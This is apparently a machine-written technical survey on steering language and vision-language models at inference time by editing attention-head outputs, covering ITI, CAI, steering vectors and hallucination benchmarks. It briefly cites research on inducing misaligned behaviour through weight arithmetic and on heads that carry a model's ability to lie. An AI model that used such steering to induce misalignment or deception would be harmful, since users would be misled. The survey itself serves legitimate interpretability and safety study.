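# Steering models through their attention heads at inference: methods, combined head signals and side effects

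## How attention heads carry image information, and how errors are scored

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. It can describe a photograph or answer questions about it, but it sometimes names an object that the photograph does not contain, an error known as object hallucination. Developers can reduce such errors by retraining the model, or by keeping its trained weights and changing some of its internal numbers while it runs, often the outputs of its attention heads. An attention head is one of several parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It determines which earlier tokens (pieces of text or image) to read and copies information from them.

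*SADI* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, describes a photograph of a lawn and includes "a person near the fence" who isn't there. Editing the scores that heads in the middle layers give to parts of the image removes the person from the description. In some of the paper's examples, the edited model also mentions real details that the unedited one missed, such as a dog's red bandana. But the edit strengthens the signal that most heads share, and the paper's limitations section notes that in a crowded scene, a real secondary object may be detected only by a head outside that majority. The edit could then remove that object along with the invented person.

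### From photograph to tokens

*Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes the three parts that most vision-language models have. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors. A projector maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words, producing image tokens. A language decoder, usually an ordinary pretrained language model, then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

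The number of image tokens depends on the projector. A linear projector keeps one token for each vector from the encoder, which gives LLaVA-1.5 its 576 image tokens. A resampler compresses the image into fewer tokens, and MiniGPT-4, which uses one, has 32. In both designs, the decoder can access the image only through these tokens. For the model to write "fence" based on the image, some head has to carry the information from an image token to the position where the model predicts the next word.

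### What one head computes

Take the last token in the sequence, at position $i$, from which the model will predict the next word. Every token $j$ has a running vector $x_j$, its residual stream, to which each component of the model adds its result. A head $h$ then does the following:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, and each $x_j$ by another to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the attention logit: $e^h_{ij} = q^h_i \cdot k^h_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vector.
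2. Softmax turns the logits into positive shares that sum to one: $A^h_{ij} = \exp(e^h_{ij}) / \sum_m \exp(e^h_{im})$.
3. A third matrix turns each $x_j$ into a value vector $v^h_j$. The head output is the average of the values, weighted by the shares: $r^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij} v^h_j$.
4. An output matrix $W^h_O$ projects the head output back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it there.

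*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that an attention head performs two separate computations. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies. A head can therefore give a large share of its attention to an image patch showing a fence and still write almost no information about fences to its output.

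Standard code stacks the outputs of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as cutting the matrix into one block per head and adding the results. A whole layer with $H$ heads is therefore a sum:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W^h_O \sum_j A^h_{ij} v^h_j + m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the contribution of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately after the heads have added their outputs to the stream. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each block, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the additive view as an approximation. The omission matters for large edits because adding a long vector to the stream makes everything else in it smaller after rescaling.

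Editing individual heads is practical because a layer adds their outputs together. Changing one head's term in the sum leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged, but it can affect later layers because they read the altered total.

### Three places to edit

The same formula with the possible edits written in:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W^h_O \Big( \sum_j \text{softmax}_j\big(e^h_{ij} + \underbrace{\delta^h_j}_{\text{logits}}\big)\, v^h_j + \underbrace{u^h}_{\text{head output}} \Big) + m_i + \underbrace{s}_{\text{residual stream}}$$

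An edit $\delta$ to the attention logits changes only how much weight a head gives each token. The head's output is still a weighted average of the context tokens' values, so at that layer the edit can strengthen or weaken existing content but cannot add new content. Liu and colleagues, for instance, raise each image token's logit by $\alpha$ times its absolute value. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a logit of 2 becomes 3 and a logit of −2 becomes −1. Other methods compute $\delta$ from a consensus map, which combines the scores of many heads into one score per image token.

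An edit $u^h$ to a head's output can add content that no token supplied. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifts the outputs of selected heads along learned directions, after the attention averaging and before the output projection. The edit reaches the residual stream as $W^h_O u^h$, so it can only change the stream in directions that the head can write to. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head usually has 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream can have tens of thousands in large models.

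An edit $s$ to the residual stream is not confined in this way, and every later head and MLP takes the result as input. Li, Patel and colleagues therefore chose to edit head outputs instead of the stream, so that they could avoid editing heads unrelated to their target and disturb the model less.

Some methods for reducing hallucination bypass all three points and adjust the final word scores or check the finished text instead. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and classifies 48 as edits of internal states, 29 of them from 2026, though the review deliberately emphasises steering.

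### Why tokens compete

Because the shares sum to one, a head cannot read more from one token without reading less from others. Suppose a head has three tokens to read: a word with logit 2, an image patch showing a dog with logit 1, and a patch showing a handbag with logit 1. Softmax gives them 58%, 21% and 21%. Adding 1 to the dog patch's logit changes the shares to 42%, 42% and 16%. The handbag patch loses about a quarter of its share, although its logit stays the same.

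Only differences between logits count; adding the same number to all of them has no effect. If an edit adds $\delta$ to every image token and to no text token, the image tokens keep their proportions among themselves, and their combined share $S$ becomes

$$S' = \frac{S e^{\delta}}{S e^{\delta} + 1 - S}$$

With $\delta = 1$, a combined share of 20% rises to about 40%. This reduces the attention on the text tokens, which include the user's instruction and the sentence the model is writing. Xu and colleagues rely on this effect deliberately. Their edit only adds to logits, and softmax then lowers the shares of the other tokens.

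### The language-habit hypothesis

Most of these methods are based on the diagnosis that the model relies on learned habits about which words go together when it should be using the picture. The idea is older than the current models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied captioning systems built on recurrent networks, one of which produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. A model that saw only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, while one that saw only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. Across variants of one system, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the words-only model would also have made.

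Later work found similar patterns in vision-language models. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested four such models on COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs. About half of the objects the models invented in each image belonged to the ten most frequent object types in the dataset. In images with a dining table, more than half belonged to the ten types that most often appear with one. Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took descriptions with an invented object, removed the image, and gave the model only the text it had written before that object. In a substantial proportion of cases, the model invented the same object again, which they call "text inertia".

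This evidence is not conclusive, because an image encoder that misreads unclear shapes as common objects, or as objects that suit the scene, would also produce the frequency pattern. Rohrbach and colleagues list visual misclassification as a second main cause. Text inertia is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the text was sufficient for the error. The model may not have ignored the image when it had one, since a misread image could have led to the same word. The distinction matters for editing heads because giving more attention to image tokens helps only if those tokens hold the right information.

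### Scoring free descriptions: CHAIR, recall and F1

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, compares the objects in a caption with those in the image. It covers 80 COCO object types, uses a synonym list to match words to them ("player" counts as "person"), and takes the true objects from both the dataset's object labels and its human-written captions. It has two levels:

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

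Their example is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. One of the three objects mentioned is wrong, so the instance-level score is 0.33. The sentence-level score for this single caption is 1. Lower scores are better on both measures.

CHAIR does not penalize omissions, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects. Researchers therefore also report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, which equals one minus instance-level CHAIR when both count the same mentions. Recall is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall to check that a drop in hallucination does not come from missing content. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$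 as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

Take a photograph with a dog, a frisbee, a car and a bench:

| Objects in the description | Hallucination? | CHAIR, instance level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, frisbee, car, person | yes | 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| dog, frisbee, car | no | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| dog, frisbee | no | 0% | 100% | 50% | 67% |

The second description is what an edit should achieve. The third also drops the car, but CHAIR gives both the same score. F1 separates them here, but it can stay the same when a model omits more objects. For example, a model that moves from 75% precision and 75% recall to 100% precision and 60% recall has the same F1, but it now omits 40% of the objects instead of 25%. A model can therefore lose detail while its CHAIR falls and its F1 stays stable, and detecting that loss requires reporting recall separately.

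All four measures use CHAIR's vocabulary of 80 object types, which includes neither "fence" nor "bandana". In the opening case, they therefore score the invented person as an error but not the bandana. They also don't score errors in colour, number or position.

CHAIR also depends heavily on caption length. If each object mention had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of captions with three mentions would contain an error, as would 57% of captions with eight. When Li, Du and colleagues changed their request to an early LLaVA from "a short caption" to "a brief description", its average caption length rose from 64.3 to 90.7 and its sentence-level CHAIR rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match.

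### Scoring yes/no answers: POPE and MME

Because of that instability, Li, Du and colleagues designed POPE, which replaces the free description with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions are about objects in the image. The other half are about absent objects, which are selected in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from "adversarial" objects that often accompany what is in the picture, such as a mouse when there is a keyboard. The original test used 500 COCO images, with six questions per image for each selection method. The version now in common use adds two datasets and has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

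Precision on POPE is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes", and F1 combines them as before. These are rates over questions, so a POPE F1 and a caption F1 are not comparable. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%, so a model with an F1 in the high sixties may be one that cannot tell present objects from absent ones. One of the five models in the original study answered "yes" to every question about frequent and adversarial objects.

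The same arithmetic weakens one argument for POPE, that its scores are stable across prompt wordings. Li, Du and colleagues found that LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 across four wordings of the question, against 3.22 for instance-level CHAIR across four caption prompts. But the LLaVA they tested answered "yes" at least 95% of the time under the standard wording, which keeps F1 close to 66.7%. Their consistency check is more convincing. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only five of those appeared in its own captions.

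POPE tests whether a model can recognise an object when asked about it. It cannot detect whether the model's descriptions have become shorter or less fluent, and it does not cover attributes, counts or positions. *H-POPE* (2024), which extends the format, describes the original as a test of coarse-grained hallucination.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is broader, with 14 subtasks. Ten test perception (existence, count, position, colour, reading text, posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks), and four test what the paper calls cognition (commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code). Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A commonsense item might show a down jacket and ask whether it suits cold weather. The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images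 with both answers correct, for a maximum of 200. Because of the pairing, always answering "yes" scores 50, below the 75 expected from random guessing, whereas POPE's F1 rewards it.

The subtasks are small. Existence, count, position and colour have 30 images each, so one changed answer can move the score by 5 points. In subtasks with 20 images, such as arithmetic and code, it can move the score by 7.5 points. Differences of that size between an edited and an unedited model may therefore come from a single question. Every answer is one word, so an edit could halve the length of every free-form description without changing any of the 14 scores.

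## Adding a learned direction to head outputs or to a whole layer

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is the original method for editing head outputs. It adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few dozen heads each time the model predicts a token. Li, Patel and colleagues designed it to reduce false answers in text-only models, and later versions for vision-language models keep most of the design.

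They started from a gap in LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023. A simple classifier could tell true answers from false ones from the model's activations, and its accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the share of the model's own answers that were true. Part of this gap arises because random guessing between "true" and "false" is right half the time, while only 32% of the model's answers were true. About half of the gap remains after allowing for this, so the activations did contain information that the answers didn't reflect.

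### How ITI chooses its heads and directions

The method needs questions with answers labelled true or false. Li, Patel and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what scholars once believed about the shape of the Earth. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which gave them 5,918 labelled pairs. They then proceeded as follows:

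1. They ran each question and answer through the model and recorded every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes $p(x) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x)$ from the head's output $x$. They used four-fifths of the pairs for training and measured accuracy on the rest.
3. They ranked all heads by this validation accuracy and kept the top $K$.
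4. For each of these heads, they averaged the outputs for true answers and the outputs for false answers. The direction $\theta^h$ points from the false average to the true one and has length one. They also measured $\sigma^h$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
5. At every token the model generates, they added $u^h = \alpha\,\sigma^h\,\theta^h$ to the output of each selected head, where $\alpha$ is the intervention strength. All other heads stayed as they were.

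Suppose a head had only two dimensions, with an average output of (0.6, 0.2) for true answers and (0.2, −0.1) for false ones. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). If the standard deviation along this direction is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 15, the edit adds a vector of length 6, or (4.8, 3.6). This is twelve times the distance between the two averages, so the edit pushes a typical "false" output far past the average for true answers and well outside the head's normal range. The edits to real heads were also large relative to the distance between averages, because Li, Patel and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 15 and true and false answers overlapped heavily even in the best head.

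Many heads' probes did no better than chance. The best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3%, and a single probe that read all the heads at once reached only 84.4%. High accuracy shows that a head's output contains the information, but the model may not use it. Huang makes this point about probes in general and recommends testing what happens when the feature changes. Removing heads is one such test, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that zeroing a few of the 84 heads in three layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clearly reduced the model's ability to lie.

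The shift $u^h$ depends on neither the question nor the tokens the head is reading. After the output projection, the shifts of all selected heads in a layer add up to one constant vector:

$$b = \alpha \sum_{h} W^h_O\, \sigma^h\, \theta^h$$

Adding the vector takes almost no computation, however many heads contribute to it. A developer can store it permanently as the bias of the layer's output projection (a constant that the layer adds to every result), and Li, Patel and colleagues released a LLaMA-2 model edited this way. But a constant vector also applies to questions the model would have answered correctly without it.

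### What the shift did to LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

A model can score 100% on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to every question, so TruthfulQA also scores whether answers are informative. Its main metric is the product of the two scores. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. In a blind check on LLaMA-7B, human raters found that these models slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness.

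The researchers had no theory to predict good values for the two settings, so they tried many combinations on LLaMA-7B and chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. The 48 heads are fewer than 5% of the model's 1,024. They also applied the method to Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions:

| Model | True × informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy |
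|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 25.7% → 25.9% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 31.9% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 33.3% → 38.9% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The LLaMA row uses directions learned from 5% of the questions, while the other two rows use directions learned from half of the questions and tested on the other half.

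Alpaca's result was the strongest for the method, since its joint score doubled with almost no loss of informativeness. Vicuna's informativeness, calculated by dividing its joint score by its truthfulness, fell from about 93% before the edit to 84% after it. Its cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary web text, rose from 2.63 to 3.36. This is a large increase, equivalent to going from an even choice among about 14 tokens to one among about 29.

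The edit barely changed LLaMA's multiple-choice score, which measures whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. The edit therefore changed the text LLaMA generated much more than which of the listed answers it ranked first.

As $\alpha$ increases, the joint score rises and then falls. Truthfulness rises, but the model also answers more questions with "I have no comment". Li, Patel and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ to the user, who may care more about avoiding false answers or about getting useful ones.

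The direction of the shift also mattered. On LLaMA-7B, shifting the same heads in random directions gave a joint score of 31.2%, hardly above the unedited 30.5%, so a shift of that size does not help in just any direction. Using the probes' weight vectors gave 34.8%, and using the differences between the averages for true and false answers gave 42.3%. The direction that best separates true from false answers was therefore not the best one for steering. This is probably because a classifier gives little weight to dimensions in which both groups vary widely, even if their averages differ there, while the difference between averages keeps those dimensions.

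Selecting heads also helped. In the comparison below, each variant uses the $\alpha$ that worked best for it, and the second shifts the same number of dimensions as the third but picks them individually from all heads:

| What the edit shifts | Best α | True × informative | True | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 2.19 |
| Individually selected dimensions | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 4.01 |
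| Top-ranked heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 |

With all heads included, the best strength was a quarter as high, and the gain was small. Picking individual dimensions gave the highest share of true answers, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and only about 71% of the answers were informative.

Prompting scored higher than ITI, however, when Li, Patel and colleagues allowed each method 5% of the questions. Putting worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a joint score of 49.5%, against 43.5% for ITI and 36.1% for fine-tuning. Using examples and ITI together gave 51.4%. Fine-tuning left the model's predictions of web text intact (cross-entropy fell slightly, to 2.10), but the researchers had alternated it with further training on web text to preserve them. ITI's practical advantages over prompting are that it takes up no space in the prompt and its strength is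 adjustable.

The directions also improved accuracy on other question sets without new tuning. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. All three tests compared the probabilities of given answers, so they could not show whether the model would reply "I have no comment" more often.

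### Tests on later models

*REAL* (2025), which proposes another way of ranking heads, reports that ITI alone failed on some newer models, namely Qwen and Llama-3.1. It suggests that the likely cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values.

The paper's own results suggest that the problem is more likely to lie in how ITI picks the heads than in grouped-query attention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also uses grouped-query attention, but shifting the 48 heads that REAL ranked highest, again along differences between averages, raised its truthfulness from 57.5% to 80.6% and its joint score from 14.8% to 32.1%. Sharing keys and values therefore doesn't prevent head shifts from working. Informativeness also rose, from 25.8% to 39.8%, though most answers were still uninformative. GPT-5 mini judged these answers, so the scores are not comparable with those for Vicuna.

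*Steering When Necessary* (2025) found the original trade-off again on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Steering more heads, or steering them more strongly, made answers more truthful but less informative. The method leaves some answers unedited and adapts the strength of the edit to each case, which lets it use larger shifts. Adapting the strength may reduce the side effects of steering, but it did not remove this trade-off.

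### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Since ITI's shifts add up to one vector per layer, a developer can also bypass the heads and add a steering vector $v$ directly to the residual stream:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha v$$

The usual way to obtain $v$ is to run two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest through the model, average the residual stream at some layer over each set, and subtract one average from the other. This is step 4 of ITI applied to the whole residual stream.

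The learned direction can also reflect anything else that differs between the two sets. Huang notes that a contrast between two prompts, an average over many paired responses and a vector derived from demonstrations differ in how much irrelevant variation they average out. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model choose between a true and a plausible false answer to each TruthfulQA question, then derives a vector by comparing the cases where it chose correctly with those where it didn't. The two groups contain different questions, and the ones the model got wrong are probably harder or about other subjects, so the vector may partly represent difficulty or topic. ITI's data largely avoid this problem because each question appears with both true and false answers. Huang's suggested controls include statements with reversed labels,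 paraphrases, and random directions of the same size.

A steering vector can point in any direction in the stream, while an edit to a single head is limited to the directions that head can write to. This limit loosens as more heads in the same layer are edited. In LLaMA-7B, it can disappear when all of them are, because the layer's 32 heads have 128 dimensions each and the stream has 4,096. ITI without head selection is therefore close to steering whole layers, so the table above roughly compares the two approaches on the same model and data. Selected heads scored 42.3% and all heads 35.4%. The comparison is rough because the all-heads variant still used a separate direction for each head, and a direction estimated in the stream itself might have worked better.

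Methods also differ in when they apply the edit. A developer can edit activations at only the last token of the prompt or, like ITI, at every token the model generates. Huang explains that models normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them. An edit at one position changes the keys and values that later layers compute there, so even a single edit can influence all subsequent text.

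*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* presents a method that edits a model's weights instead of its activations. The developer fine-tunes the model twice on small datasets, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and subtracts one weight change from the other. This gives a direction in weight space that the developer can add to the model or remove from it. In tests of reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and inducing misaligned behaviour, the method often gave stronger control than activation steering on unfamiliar kinds of input before the model's general abilities degraded.

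Editing weights and steering activations overlap, though. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, which is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Changing the weights that store this vector changes what the model adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap also found that the vectors of individual neurons, which need no additional training or labels, steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

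### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A widely read paper from November 2026 turned out to describe steering of this kind. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way of programming in which a language model reasons about another network's weights and rewrites them directly.

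The small model's main problem was that it got stuck in loops, repeating the same few lines, and 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged the residual stream over the productive texts and over the looping texts, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to length one to get a loop direction $u$. This is the standard contrastive method for making a steering vector.

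Astra then built the direction into the weights. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors $w_j$, the columns of its last matrix, each multiplied by the current activation $h_j$ of one neuron. Astra changed selected columns by subtracting a multiple of their component along $u$:

$$w_j \rightarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the column contributes nothing along the loop direction $u$. With $\alpha = 6$, the value Astra settled on, its contribution changes sign and becomes five times as large. For example, the edit changes a component of 0.2 along $u$ to −1.0. When the neuron's activation is 3, the column's contribution to the stream along $u$ therefore changes from 0.6, towards looping, to −3.0, away from it. The edit has no effect when the activation is zero.

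Added over all columns, the change to the stream is

$$x \leftarrow x + (v \cdot h)\,u, \qquad v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)$$

with $v_j = 0$ for the columns that Astra left alone. ITI adds the same vector at every token, but here the direction is fixed while the strength depends on the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, reached the same conclusion independently and classify the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering. They could improve on it by training the vector that determines how hard to push. Barry computed that vector with a linear program, an optimisation method much older than language models. The program looked for a push that was strong on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones. It changed one-eighth as many weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for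 Astra's edit in the same test.

In Astra's trial runs, as in the ITI results, a stronger edit to fewer components worked at least as well as a weaker edit to all of them. On training problems, accuracy was about 9% without an edit and 12.5% with a random direction. Editing every column in two layers at $\alpha = 3$ gave 48%, while editing only 64 columns per layer at $\alpha = 6$ gave 55%. Each trial used a fresh batch of problems, so the true difference between the last two figures may be small.

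The source of the direction seems to matter, but it is unclear how much. Wang and colleagues report that Astra's short synthetic texts were substantially more effective than the small model's real outputs. In Barry's tests, a direction built from real outputs scored 47.8% on MATH-500, about four points below Astra's direction, but it scored slightly higher than Astra's on a test of instruction following.

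A steering vector can also work at a fixed strength. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradients to change between 140 and 139,750 of the same model's weights. The changes were concentrated on the most nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. A weight that always multiplies nearly the same number acts like a bias, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as an edit confined to those channels. That edit therefore amounted to adding steering vectors, which Li, Patel and colleagues had also done through a bias.

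In Syed's tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit solved 52.1% of the problems and Syed's solved about 46%. With a limit of 4,000, Syed's solved 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's solved 62.2% at the longer limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's alone.

The edit removed an obstacle to using mathematical ability that the model already had. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

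### Shifting heads towards how they work during captioning

A constant shift to a vision-language model's heads has a similar limit. It contains no information about the photograph, so it can help only if the model has already extracted the right information and is failing to use it. *CAI* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a sign that this happens. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B describes a photograph correctly when asked for a caption but invents a helmet when asked a different question about it. Across 1,000 COCO images, caption requests increased attention to the image, relative to other questions, in about 66% of the model's heads and in 30 of its 32 layers.

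Caption-sensitive Attention Intervention (CAI) shifts head outputs towards those produced during captioning. It first tries 13 wordings of a caption request and selects the one that changes attention least relative to ordinary questions. For each of 1,000 image-question pairs, the model then processes the image once with the caption request and once with the question. CAI blocks the last token's attention to text in both runs, so each head's output at that token comes only from image tokens. It trains a classifier for each head to predict from this output which request the model received, and selects the $K$ heads with the most accurate classifiers.

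For the shift itself, CAI restores attention to text and averages the difference in head outputs over all $B$ pairs:

$$S^h = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(r^h_{b,\text{caption}} - r^h_{b,\text{question}}\right), \qquad u^h = \alpha\, S^h$$

As in ITI, the developer adds $u^h$ to the outputs of the selected heads, but without the factor $\sigma$. The method needs no examples of hallucinations because its two groups differ in the request, not in whether the answer is correct. But the head outputs include information from the text, so $S^h$ may also contain traces of the caption request's wording.

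On POPE's COCO questions, CAI raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5.7 for LLaVA-NeXT and 3.7 for Qwen-VL-Chat. It also scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than VTI, an earlier method that steers whole layers, for all three models and all three ways of selecting absent objects.

These accuracies hide what changed. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are in the image, so accuracy and F1 together determine two separate rates, how often the model recognises a present object and how often it wrongly says "yes" to an absent one. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the published scores imply the following rates:

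| Absent objects | Rate | Unedited | VTI (layers) | CAI (heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | present objects recognised | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| | wrong "yes" | 6.2% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Frequent | present objects recognised | 73% | 82% | 85% |
| | wrong "yes" | 9.0% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Adversarial | present objects recognised | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| | wrong "yes" | 14.8% | 14.9% | 16.6% |

CAI's gain came almost entirely from recognising more of the objects present. Wrong "yes" answers, which are the hallucinations in this test, hardly changed for random and frequent objects and became more common for adversarial ones. On this model, the layer-level method VTI recognised fewer present objects than the head-level CAI and was less accurate, but it gave fewer wrong "yes" answers in all three settings.

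The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing heads, because CAI and VTI also obtain their directions differently. The two methods' other results are close. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 96 open questions about images, 63.5% of the unedited LLaVA's answers contained a hallucination, against 52.2% with VTI and 51.0% with CAI. The two methods differ by about one answer. On MME's existence, count, position and colour subtasks, CAI scored 641.6 and VTI 619.0 out of 800, a difference that could come from as few as five answers.

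CAI modestly reduced hallucination in free descriptions. In captions of up to 64 tokens, it lowered LLaVA's sentence-level CHAIR by 3.6 points and its instance-level CHAIR by 1.3. It also raised 13 of the 14 scores on MME, which tests short-answer abilities.

### Shifting heads by function

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied the ITI formula to particular skills. They built CogVision, a dataset that splits 1,409 visual reasoning questions into 5,744 subquestions, each labelled with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling visual knowledge or doing arithmetic. They then used a probe for each head and function to find the heads whose outputs best distinguished that function from the others.

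To strengthen a function, Jiang and colleagues took the average output of its heads on subquestions that the model answered correctly and subtracted the average on those it answered incorrectly. They multiplied this difference by $\sigma^h$ and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, then added it to the heads' outputs. Their formula does not normalize the difference, so this $\alpha$ is not directly comparable with ITI's 15.

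In the leading example, InternVL3-8B's accuracy at recalling visual knowledge rose from 88.54% to 91.67%. All the published scores for this function are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that the test had 96 subquestions and the model answered three more correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had one of the larger gains, rising from 69.8% to 74.6% on inference, or about six more correct answers. Across six models and eight functions, more than 30 scores rose and at least six fell. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got worse at extracting information from text (48.0% to 44.7%), and the smaller Gemma model got worse at recognising objects (33.9% to 31.0%).

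Most of the changes were gains, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but the individual changes are too small to show that any one function improved. The directions may also point partly towards easy questions and not only towards better use of a skill, because the correctly answered subquestions are different from the incorrectly answered ones. On three outside benchmarks, changes ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of three points, and four of the six models showed no change on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. Jiang and colleagues saw much larger effects when they suppressed a function's heads than when they shifted them.

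## Finding influential heads and scaling them up or down

Instead of adding a fixed vector to a head's output, a developer can multiply the output by a number. What the head then adds to the residual stream still depends on what it has read. With a multiplier $g^h$ for each head, a layer becomes

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} g^h\, W^h_O\, r^h_i + m_i$$

Multiplying a head's output by 0 ablates the head, a multiplier between 0 and 1 weakens it, and one above 1 strengthens it. Scaling cannot add information that no head carries, so successful steering depends almost entirely on picking the right heads.

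A developer can also scale only part of a head's output. The output is a sum over tokens, and grouping the tokens by kind splits it into three parts:

$$r^h = r^h_{\text{image}} + r^h_{\text{text}} + r^h_{\text{system}}$$

The text part comes from the user's request and the answer so far, and the system part comes from the instructions at the start of the conversation. Those instructions often receive a lot of attention but contribute little meaning.

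### Scoring a head by removing it

To find the heads behind invented objects, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 COCO images and marked each object word as real or hallucinated. They then set the output of one component $c$ to zero, left the rest of the model intact, and measured how much less probable the hallucinated words became:

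$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t\,:\,y_t\ \text{hallucinated}} \Big[P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - P_{\setminus c}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

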